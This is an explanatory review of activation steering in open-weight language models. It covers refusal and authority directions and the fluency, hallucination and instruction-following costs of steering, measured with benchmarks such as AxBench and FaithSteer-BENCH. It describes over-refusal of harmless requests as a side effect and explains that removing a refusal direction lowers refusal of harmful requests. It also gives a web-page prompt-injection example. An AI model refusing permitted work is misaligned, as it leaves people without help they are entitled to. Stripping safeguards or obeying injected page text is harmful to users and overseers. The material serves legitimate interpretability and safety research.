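# Side effects of steering refusal and authority in language models: fluency, hallucination and instruction following

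## What activation-level interventions change in a model

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers it computes internally while it runs, without changing its trained weights. Researchers have used steering to make models refuse harmful requests more or less often, to change the topic or tone of their text, and to change whose instructions and claims they defer to. Such an edit rarely affects only one behaviour. A model steered towards refusing dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones, write worse prose or get more facts wrong. A side effect is a change in any behaviour other than the target, and specificity is the degree to which steering changes only the target.

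Steering requires access to a model's internals, so most of the published evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models tested have 2 to 32 billion parameters. How well the results apply to commercial frontier models is largely unknown.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. It turns every token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation.

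Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, a paper on finding steering directions automatically, write the computation as two additions per layer. If xᵢ is the activation for the token at position i, then

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (at the next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attn is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. MLP is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Both read from and add to a running vector called the residual stream. Because each layer adds to this stream, a vector inserted at one layer carries through to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next token.

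### Finding a direction and editing along it

Steering rests on the idea that a concept corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of activations. The usual way to estimate that direction is a difference of means. A researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, records the activations at the same layer and token position, averages each set and subtracts:

r = μ₊ − μ₋

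Dividing r by its length gives a steering direction v of length 1. Two prompts can be enough to find a direction. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it at the input of one layer. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, more than 90% of the completions by GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

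This edit is activation addition. For an activation h and a steering strength α,

h' = h + αv

Projection removal takes away the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

h' = h − (h·v)v

The dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v. Suppose h = (3, 4) and the direction is v = (1, 0). Addition with α = 2 gives (5, 4). Removal subtracts the component h·v = 3 and gives (0, 4). Neither edit changes the second number. Addition moves every activation by the same amount, whereas removal leaves (0, 4) unchanged and shifts (30, 4) by 30. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, also put a coefficient on removal, h' = h − α(h·v)v, so α = 0.5 removes half the component and turns (3, 4) into (1.5, 4).

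Siu and colleagues point out that harmless prompts may also have a small component along a refusal direction, which full removal deletes. If harmless prompts average 1 along v, setting every activation's component along v to 0 puts ordinary requests in an unusual state. An affine variant of the edit restores the harmless average after the removal, which in the example gives (1, 4).

A third kind of edit uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary and to reconstruct the activation from them. Each feature has its own direction. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted such features from Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 24,576 features, with 32 active at a time, for a small Microsoft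 model in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. To clamp a feature, they set its value to a constant and left the other features unchanged. They then decoded the result, added back the part of the activation that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and passed the sum to the next layer.

The arithmetic makes clamping a close relative of activation addition. If the feature's value was z, its direction is d and the clamp value is c, then the edit amounts to

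h' = h + (c − z)d

The strength of the intervention therefore varies by token, depending on how far the feature's activation was from c. Nothing changes if the activation was already c, while an inactive feature is shifted by the full value of c.

### Refusal directions

A refusal direction is a direction in a model's activations that makes the model more likely to decline a request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in its current form in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They contrasted harmful and harmless instructions in open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction from the activations lowered refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. They concluded that a single direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

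Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that refusal depends on a single direction. They computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hateful requests, of questions too incomplete to answer and of requests that presuppose a human body. They measured the similarity between two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, the typical cosine was 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. After the direction derived from safety refusals was removed, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable and similar non-safety requests.

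Yet when Joad and colleagues added the directions, they saw almost the same behaviour from each. In Gemma, all eleven pushed refusal of harmful prompts to between 92 and 100% and refusal of benign prompts to between 93 and 100%. Part of that agreement must be a ceiling effect, since directions that make a model refuse nearly everything will have similar refusal rates. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B-Chat, which left both rates at about 50%, the starting level set by the test set's design. The wording of the responses did differ between directions. One direction produced terse expressions of confusion, another moral judgements, and a third reminders that the model is not human.

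The paper's explanation is that the eleven kinds of refusal share a core of sparse autoencoder features, and each adds features of its own for style and subject. The evidence covers three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the paper makes no claim about much larger ones. This matters for measuring side effects because the refusal direction is always an estimate from a particular set of prompts, and two estimates with equal refusal rates may produce quite different text.

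### Two kinds of authority

An authority direction tracks how much weight the model gives to the source of an instruction or a claim. Instruction authority concerns whose instructions the model follows, while source authority concerns whose factual claims it accepts. Developers intend models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) outranks the user's message, and both outrank outside text such as a web page or tool output.

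Suppose an assistant looks up a museum's opening hours. If the web page contains the sentence "tell the user to book through this site" and the assistant obeys, it has given the page instruction authority that the page should not have. If the page instead states a wrong closing time, labelled as verified, and the assistant abandons a correct answer for it, the failure is one of source authority. A model could follow the instruction hierarchy perfectly and still make this second mistake, because the page with the wrong time contains no instruction.

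Kumar and Chopra study source authority, and their direction shows how a difference of means can be made to isolate something fairly abstract. Each trivia question appears in a neutral form (N), with a verified source endorsing the correct answer (C), and with the same source endorsing a wrong one (W). The direction is the normalised sum

(μ_C − μ_N) + (μ_W − μ_N)

Combining the two shifts keeps what they have in common and reduces the influence of whether the endorsed answer is true. It does not completely isolate authority. As the paper acknowledges, the neutral prompt contains no endorsement, so the direction also reflects the mere presence of one.

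### Why an edit spills over

Difference of means captures everything that separates the two sets of prompts, including unintended differences. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, lists such correlated concepts among the main obstacles to precise steering. Better prompts would help, but geometry also limits precision. Models represent more features than they have neurons (superposition), so the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular.

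In the two-number example, suppose a second behaviour depends on the direction w = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) extends 5 units along w. Adding v with α = 2 raises this to 6.2, and removing v lowers it to 3.2, even though both interventions target only v. For addition, the change along w equals α(v·w), so it grows in proportion to the strength α and is zero only if the directions are perpendicular. Here v·w is 0.6, within the range that Joad and colleagues found between kinds of refusal. The survey by Wehner and colleagues includes side effects between behaviours that seem much less related. Steering towards happiness made one model refuse fewer harmful requests, and steering for awareness of gender increased biases about age. Researchers can subtract overlaps they know about, as Kumar and Chopra do with the direction for the model's assistant persona before they remove the authority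 direction, but this doesn't correct overlaps that haven't been identified.

Even a perpendicular edit can have side effects, because later layers transform it. In the two equations for a layer, a change to xᵢ enters the attention step for that token and all later ones, then the nonlinear MLP. Two directions that are independent at the edited layer may well interact three layers later. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that steered activations drift further from natural ones as the strength grows or as the intervention accumulates across tokens, and that the text becomes less fluent and more repetitive.

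That drift suggests another reason for spillover, which is that the edit may push activations outside the range on which the model learned to operate. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the added vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself. In the example, α = 20 turns (3, 4), which has length 5, into (23, 4), which has length about 23, and the later layers may not handle such a vector sensibly.

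Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, built a model based on this explanation. For each prompt, they compared the probabilities of two matched answers, one expressing the target concept and one its opposite, in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The preference for the target rose almost linearly at low steering strengths and then flattened. They used the combined probability of the two answers to measure whether the model could still do the task. This probability was highest with almost no steering and fell as the strength increased in either direction. They assume that ordinary activations lie near a low-dimensional surface and that the remaining layers decode points off that surface unreliably. Their curves fit the data well, but this does not establish that the assumed geometry is correct. Small fine-tuning updates to the weights gave similar curves, so the trade-off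 is not unique to steering.

Luo and colleagues come closer to testing whether steering harms text by pushing activations out of their normal range. They trained a second network on a billion activations from Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, then used it to move steered activations back towards that range. At the same steering effect, the text was more fluent. In one case, ordinary feature steering had produced a loop ("the determination of the method for the determination of the method"), and the corrected version produced a readable sentence. The improvement suggests that leaving the normal range causes some of the harm. The correction did not remove the trade-off between steering effect and fluency, however, so other causes may also contribute. Some edits also stay close to the normal range. Wehner and colleagues cite work in which steering shifted the distribution of activations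 only slightly, and they expect trouble mainly at high strengths or when steering several concepts at once.

The most important side effects here are losses of fluency, factual accuracy and instruction following. Text loses fluency when it becomes less grammatical, less coherent or more repetitive than it would be without steering. A model loses factual accuracy when it gives more false answers or invents more facts, which is usually called hallucination. It loses instruction following when its output meets fewer of the prompt's explicit demands, such as its task, format or length. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) describes the losses of fluency and instruction following as growing steadily with steering strength. These side effects can occur separately. For example, a steered model can state a falsehood fluently, or it can refuse a harmless request (over-refusal) in well-written sentences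 that leave the user's task undone.

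## How fluency, accuracy and instruction following are measured

Researchers measure side effects by running the same prompts through a model with and without steering and comparing the outputs. A third run uses a random vector of the same size as the steering vector, to show how much damage a change of that size does regardless of its direction. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) notes that existing evaluations mostly test whether steering changes the behavior it targets. To measure side effects, researchers mostly borrow tests from general language-model evaluation, which can miss problems that matter for steering.

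### Fluency

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives probability pₜ to the token that actually appears at position t, then over T tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

A sequence of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.25, has a perplexity of 4. If one of those probabilities falls to 0.01, the perplexity rises to about 8.9. Researchers test a steered model by generating text with it and measuring that text's perplexity under the unsteered model.

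High perplexity often means broken grammar or random words, but successful steering raises it too. A well-written paragraph about weddings is improbable under the original model if the question was about tax. Perplexity can also be misleadingly low when a text loops, because each repetition is easy to predict. Stock refusals are predictable too, so a model that refused every request this way would probably have low perplexity.

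Counting repeated word sequences catches the loops. The looping phrase that Luo and colleagues reported, "the determination of the method for the determination of the method", has ten pairs of adjacent words, of which only six (60%) are distinct. An ordinary sentence of that length would be close to 100%. The percentage depends on length, so the texts compared should be equally long. The measure also penalises code and lists, which repeat for good reasons, and gives a perfect score to a string of random words. Many steering studies penalise repeated tokens during generation, which can suppress the repetition that the count is meant to detect. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) sampled without this penalty in *AxBench*, a benchmark for comparing steering methods, because they thought this was closer to ordinary use.

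Another approach compares the steered and unsteered probabilities for the next token directly. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p as the unsteered distribution and q as the steered one,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 before steering and 0.5 each afterwards, the divergence is about 0.08. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports the divergence at the steered token position for a base model of 1.5 billion parameters, which the researchers steered to rely more on text supplied in the prompt:

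| Steering strength | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.019 | 0.076 | 0.117 | 0.170 | 0.303 |
| Matched random vector | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.095 | 0.181 |

At every strength, the random vector produced more than half as much divergence as the steering vector, so much of the change seems to come from disturbing the activations in any direction. The steering vector's divergence passed 0.1, a threshold Arditi and colleagues had used in their work on refusal, between strengths 20 and 25. But the model's accuracy on questions without supplied text stayed at 31 to 32% up to a strength of 25, and fell to 28% only at 40. Divergence can rise sharply before accuracy falls, partly because it also includes the intended effect and harmless swaps between synonyms. When measured at a single position, it can also miss drift that builds up later in a long answer.

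Judge models are the most flexible option. A second language model rates the output and can recognise awkward phrasing that no formula covers. AxBench shows that the ratings depend heavily on the judge's instructions.

### Factual accuracy

MMLU is a common check for lost knowledge. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to chemistry, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. TruthfulQA is narrower. Its 817 questions test whether a model repeats common falsehoods, such as popular myths about health. A steered model could score worse on TruthfulQA because it has become more agreeable, without having lost any knowledge. Open-ended factual questions require the model to produce a name, date or explanation itself. They are harder to grade because the evaluator needs either a list of accepted answers or a judge model.

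Refusal steering complicates all of these tests because it adds abstentions. Suppose an unsteered model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly. After steering, it answers 50 correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines the other 20. Overall accuracy has fallen from 60% to 50%, but accuracy on the questions it attempted has risen from 60% to 62.5%, and the number of wrong answers has dropped from 40 to 30. An evaluator who reports only overall accuracy could conclude that steering damaged the model's knowledge, when it may only have made the model decline more often.

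Refusing to answer can lower a model's MMLU score but raise its truthfulness score on TruthfulQA. MMLU normally counts an abstention as an error, while the free-answer version of TruthfulQA counts a reply such as "I have no comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false. TruthfulQA's separate informativeness score can expose this, but only if researchers report it. The clearest solution is to report correct, wrong and declined answers separately.

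### Instruction following

IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a ban on commas or an answer in a particular data format. It has roughly 500 prompts, some with several constraints. A response that meets two of three constraints gets two thirds of the credit when the evaluator counts constraints, and none when the evaluator counts prompts. IFEval uses no judge model, so results are easy to reproduce. But the program does not check whether the content makes sense. A 300-word response full of false statements can satisfy a request for 300 words, and a one-line refusal satisfies a request for fewer than 100.

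AxBench evaluates only part of a response's content. Wu and colleagues steered two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, towards 500 concepts for each of four model layers while the models answered ordinary instructions. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, then gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2. The concept score rates how well the response includes the target concept, the instruct score rates how related it is to the instruction, and the fluency score rates how natural it sounds. Separate scores were necessary because a single rating from the judge usually failed to reflect a missing concept when the response followed the instruction.

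The overall score is the harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruct + 1/fluency)

The harmonic mean of scores of 2, 2 and 1 is 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, while the ordinary average is 1.67. If the 1 were a 0, the harmonic mean would be 0 by convention, while the ordinary average would be 1.33. A response that expresses the concept perfectly in fluent prose but ignores the question therefore scores 0 overall.

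Even after Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept, difference-of-means steering averaged 0.239 out of 2. Sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.165 when added and 0.088 when clamped. Prompting the model to include the concept averaged 0.894. The lowest overall score above 0 is 1, which a response gets for three scores of 1, so an average of 0.239 means that at most 24% of responses scored above 0 on all three. For added sparse autoencoder features, the maximum is about 17%. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the general conclusion about sparse autoencoders and argues, also using AxBench ratings, that they can outperform simple baselines.

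AxBench shows a clear side effect of steering, with the instruct score falling for every method as steering strength increased. But the score is easy to misread, because the judge is told to rate only whether the response is on the same topic as the request, regardless of coherence or informativeness. A response could ignore a word limit, omit half the task and still get a 2.

The three scores also don't measure whether the text is true. In one published example, researchers asked Gemma-2-9B to explain natural selection while steering it towards positive sentiment with a sparse autoencoder feature. The model described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic participants, which is useless as an explanation of evolution. The judge still gave the text 1 for concept, 1 for instruct and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2, far above the average for the method.

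### Damage that a good score can miss

A multiple-choice question usually depends on one token, the letter of the answer. A long answer may require hundreds, with the steering vector acting on each of them and each new token depending on the earlier ones. Suppose steering gives each token an independent 0.1% chance of derailing the answer. A one-token answer would go wrong 0.1% of the time, but a 500-token answer would go wrong about 39% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a model with an unchanged MMLU score could still write bad essays. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) criticises evaluations that reduce behaviour to a single token such as "Yes" or "No" for similar reasons, and compares generated text instead.

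Scores can also exaggerate the damage. If the grading program looks for a letter from A to D and the steered model writes out the correct answer in a sentence, the program may mark it wrong, even though the model has become worse only at following the format. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing the probabilities of the four letters instead of having the model write an answer. This guarantees an answer to every question, but it hides cases where the model gives the right letter the highest probability and would still refuse to write it. It is better to count unreadable answers separately and read a sample of them. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* does something similar. It reports the share of non-decisive answers, 41% in one case, next to each result from steering the model against its target behaviour.

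Aggregate metrics can also hide damage to outputs that steering was not meant to change. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, examined steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Aggregate metrics masked this difference.

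Suppose, for example, that a score averages the reductions in stereotyped and unrelated outputs. If steering reduces stereotyped outputs by 20 points and leaves unrelated outputs unchanged, the average reduction is 10 points. The average is also 10 if steering reduces only unrelated outputs by 20 points, although it has then missed its target completely. To explain its findings, the paper hypothesises that fine-tuning concentrates activations along fewer directions, which makes unrelated behaviours harder to separate. The practical point holds even if that hypothesis is wrong, and it matters for refusal steering because the chat models that people want to steer have all been fine-tuned.

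The effects of steering also vary between prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes how steering can have a positive effect on average but no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts. Side effects could vary in the same way, so an average loss of 1 point might be a tiny loss in every subject or a severe loss in one.

### How many test items a small loss requires

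Many steering studies test a few hundred items, which is enough to find a collapse but not a modest loss. Take a model with 70% accuracy and two independent runs of 300 items each, one with steering and one without. The standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 300) ≈ 0.037

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±7 points. A measured loss of 5 points would be compatible with no loss at all, and also with a loss of 12.

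To have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level, each run would need

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.02² ≈ 8,200 items

MMLU is large enough for this, but TruthfulQA and IFEval are not.

Testing the same items in both runs helps a great deal, because items with the same result in both no longer add noise. Suppose steering turns 3.5% of the items from right to wrong and 1.5% from wrong to right. The net loss is still 2 points, but only 5% of the items have changed, and the requirement falls to

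n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 980 items

With 300 paired items, the interval would be about ±2.5 points instead of ±7. Pairing helps less when steering changes many answers in both directions. If 20% of the items changed, the researcher would need about 3,900 items. Random sampling also adds changes unrelated to steering, which is a reason to generate the answers deterministically.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model mentioned above, MMLU accuracy fell from 42.3 to 40.0% at strength 20, on 1,000 items. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* reports this as not significant, since the drop is about one standard error and a matched random vector had a comparable effect. That is fair, but the result doesn't show that steering was harmless, because the 95% interval extends from a gain of 2 points to a loss of more than 6 if the runs are treated as independent. Accuracy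 on ARC, a set of science questions, was almost unchanged, going from 75.4 to 75.2%.

Testing many behaviours at once increases the risk of false alarms. With 20 tests at the 5% level and no real side effects, a researcher should expect about one. To limit these errors, *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are not real.

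### One fixed strength under changed prompts

AxBench chooses the best steering strength separately for each concept. A developer who deploys a steered model has to fix the strength in advance, for requests phrased in many different ways. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) tested steering under this constraint. For each method and model, it used separate calibration data to find the strength with the greatest effect on the target, then kept that strength fixed.

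They reported results for four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and eight target behaviours, including refusal. A method had to pass three tests, which the benchmark calls gates:

- **Control:** the average probability of the target answer must reach at least 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15. Accuracy on the target must rise by at least 5 points, with little variation between prompts.
- **General ability:** average accuracy on MMLU and three other benchmarks may fall by no more than 2 points.
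- **Robustness:** the steered model must keep at least 80% of its original target probability in the worst of six altered conditions.

Five of the six altered conditions change the prompt by giving the model a role, imposing a rule, replacing the option letters with numbers, translating the question into Chinese, or encoding it in Base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and symbols. In the sixth, the researchers compute the steering direction from a fraction of the usual examples.

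For refusal, Ding and colleagues ran the full set of tests on two methods, difference of means and Inference-Time Intervention (ITI). ITI trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations and steers along the direction the classifier finds.

| Model | Method | Target probability, before → after | General accuracy (points) | Lowest share of effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Difference of means | 0.65 → 0.77 | +1.5 | 0.66 |
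| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ITI | 0.65 → 0.77 | −11.3 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Difference of means | 0.67 → 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.64 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | ITI | 0.67 → 0.75 | −6.0 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Difference of means | 0.62 → 0.66 | −1.8 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ITI | 0.62 → 0.65 | −7.3 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-7B | Difference of means | 0.42 → 0.58 | +0.3 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-7B | ITI | 0.42 → 0.64 | −5.3 | 0.72 |

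All eight combinations failed the control gate. In every model, difference of means passed the general-ability gate and ITI failed it. The comparison in Llama-2-7B-Chat is the most informative, because both methods raised the target probability to 0.77 but only ITI damaged general accuracy. Ding and colleagues suggest that the ITI direction overlaps more with directions the model needs for other tasks. But the measured overlap was only slightly larger for ITI, with a cosine of 0.086 compared with 0.078. Their diagnostics also show that ITI moved the activations about 64 times as far as difference of means did, which seems a more likely cause.

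The measured side effects also depend on the benchmark. With a third method, based on principal components, Llama-2-7B-Chat lost an average of 20 points on the reading test RACE, 16 on the science test OpenBookQA and 14 on MMLU. It gained almost 4 points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, so testing on GLUE alone would have shown an improvement.

The robustness results need more caution. Base64 produced the largest and most consistent losses, and brought the target probability to between 0.46 and 0.51 for every model and method tested, roughly what guessing between two answers would give. The Base64 results include no unsteered run, so they don't show whether steering failed or the model couldn't read the question. The gate also favours weak steering. Gemma-7B with difference of means was the only combination to pass, but its target probability started at 0.58, so it needed to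 keep only 0.46, which random guessing would achieve.

Replacing letters with numbers reduced Qwen2.5-7B's refusal accuracy under difference-of-means steering from 82% to 56%, but reduced the average probability of the target answer only from 0.66 to 0.61. Many of the probabilities were presumably close to 0.5, where a small shift changes which answer is more likely. A reader could easily mistake the effect of such a format change for the loss of a behaviour.

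Some of the differences are also small relative to the noise. The refusal accuracies on unaltered prompts are all multiples of 2 points, which suggests a test of 50 questions. If so, the required gain of 5 points amounts to three questions. The unsteered Llama-2-13B-Chat scored between 44% and 47% on OpenBookQA in different runs, and Qwen2.5-7B passed the general-ability gate by only a quarter of a point. The published hallucination figures for Llama-2-7B-Chat are identical to those for another behaviour, acceptance of correction, so they are probably a copying error. The larger losses under ITI are harder to attribute to noise because they appear in all four models. But every test in FaithSteer-BENCH is multiple-choice, so a model steered with a method that passed all three gates might still write repetitive text or invent facts in a long answer.

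## Fluency and relevance as steering gets stronger

Fluency and relevance usually decline as steering gets stronger, but how soon depends on the model, the layer and the behaviour. Most research on this decline concerns topics, personality traits and styles, but *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) measured the side effects of steering refusal. None of the main studies of steering strength steered instruction authority or source authority, though some included sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

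### Fifty behaviours in one model

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Meta's Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, which did not include refusal or authority. They chose personality traits such as extraversion, misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, stock characters such as a pirate, public figures such as Marie Curie, and stylistic features such as capital letters.

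For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that encouraged neutral or opposite behaviour. They combined each prompt with 20 questions, took the difference of means at layer 15, and added the resulting vector with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 0 to 100 for the target trait, coherence and relevance to the question. They compared steering with prompting, where they simply instructed a model to take on the persona.

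Mean coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Mean relevance was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. The trait scores varied much more between groups:

| Target | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

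Steering for style reliably produced double spacing, but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply the facts needed to imitate Marie Curie. That is plausible, though they tested only one layer, and another might have worked better for public figures. Hallucination was among the easiest behaviours to increase, with scores more than 60 points above prompting. But the experiment steered towards hallucination, so it doesn't show that steering towards another behaviour makes a model hallucinate.

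The losses of coherence and relevance may be inflated by averaging over steering strengths that nobody would use. The paper describes both averages as covering "all trials" without giving the strengths used, and reports that coherence and relevance approached zero at large coefficients. Suppose coherence fell in a straight line from 88 without steering to 5 at a coefficient of 20. The average over coefficients 1 to 20 would be about 44, even though coherence at a coefficient of 3 would still be about 76.

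The trait scores don't seem to have been averaged in the same way. Bas and Novak write that personality traits peaked lower than stock characters and faded early as the coefficient rose, but personality traits have the highest average in the table. The trait scores may therefore have been measured at better-chosen steering strengths than the coherence scores. The study shows that steering can badly damage this model's text, but not that a well-tuned vector would halve coherence.

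### The dose curve

As Bas and Novak increased the steering coefficient, the trait score rose, peaked at a low to moderate coefficient and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. Very weak steering has little effect. Somewhat stronger steering produces the target behaviour clearly and leaves the text readable, but beyond that range the text becomes repetitive or incoherent.

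Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain much of this curve with a simplified model. They treat a concept as a set of tokens and assume that the model has learned its training data perfectly. For each token z, M(z) is its average log-probability in contexts that express the target concept, minus its average in the contrasting contexts. If p(z) is the token's probability without steering, their assumptions imply that its probability at strength α is

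p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(y) exp(αM(y))

where the sum covers every token y. Suppose a model steered towards joy has three candidates for the next word, with M equal to 0 for "ordinary", 1 for "pleasant" and 2 for "joyful":

| Strength | "ordinary" | "pleasant" | "joyful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 6 | 0% | 2% | 98% |

As steering gets stronger, "pleasant" becomes more likely at first, but then its probability falls almost to zero because "joyful" gains faster. Most tokens rise and fall this way, and a few eventually take nearly all the probability. The model then keeps producing the same words.

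The formula also shows why weak steering can seem free. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure damage by cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, on the training text. For small α, it increases by approximately

½ Var(M) α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the possible next tokens, averaged across contexts. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. They conclude that steering always harms overall performance, but this follows partly from the assumption that the unsteered model already matches its training data, since any change would then make its predictions worse. It doesn't mean that steering must reduce accuracy on every task.

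In a real model, the layers after the edit rescale the residual stream before they use it. With v = (1, 0), a strength of 200 turns the activation (3, 4) into (203, 4), and almost nothing of the original remains after rescaling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the strength grows without limit, the output comes to depend only on the steering vector, so the answer can't be relevant to the prompt.

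They tested the theory on eleven models, from a few million to several billion parameters, with twelve concepts that included joy, evil and sycophancy but not refusal. In every model, loss on a million tokens of web text rose as steering strength moved away from zero in either direction. The target concept usually became more common as strength increased, but in some cases punctuation became the most likely next token and the concept became less common. This may be why the trait scores in Bas and Novak's study fell at high coefficients, since it is hard for a judge to detect a trait in incoherent text.

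Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend choosing a steering strength by first finding the point at which the output degenerates. Among the strengths below that point, the developer then picks the one with the greatest effect on the target while keeping the loss within a fixed limit. The best strength still varies by prompt.

Early reports of small side effects, such as Turner and colleagues' 2023 paper introducing activation addition, came mostly from tests of weaker steering. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias and politics. MMLU accuracy held up at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond them. But MMLU did not detect every side effect within that range. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for the immigration feature.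 O'Brien and colleagues found a similar trade-off between steering and general performance with a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini.

### Why the usable range differs

A coefficient has no fixed meaning across layers or models because activations differ in length. Adding 2 along v to (3, 4), which has length 5, is a large change. Adding 2 to (30, 40), which has length 50, is a small one. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore defines strength as a fraction of the activation's length, written ‖h‖:

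h' = h + α‖h‖v

With α = 0.4, the edit adds 2 to the first activation and 20 to the second.

This makes strengths easier to compare, but the same fraction may not be safe at every layer or in every model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its coefficients by the typical length of activations at each layer. In a model with 2 billion parameters, that length was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the same settings pushed activations about 2.5 times as far at layer 24. The paper attributes the collapse of coherence at layer 24 to this larger push. But relative to the activations, the push was no larger than at layer 22, so layer 24 was probably also more fragile. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), which steered single neurons, also found that depth affected the point of collapse, but the model's architecture mattered more.

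Models also differ in how much steering they tolerate. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) steered several models towards and away from sycophancy. Mistral produced usable text at every tested coefficient from −2.5 to 2.5 and none at −6. At extreme positive coefficients both Mistral and Llama failed completely, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini remained usable over a wider range. In Llama 3.1 8B, mild steering away from sycophancy left the text intact, but the lowest rate of sycophancy was within the margin of error of the unsteered rate.

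The damage from steering also depends on the direction. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, it depends on the variance of M, which is different for every direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared honesty and compassion under the same steering method. For compassion, the cross-entropy of the text was lowest near the best operating point, but for honesty it rose at higher coefficients.

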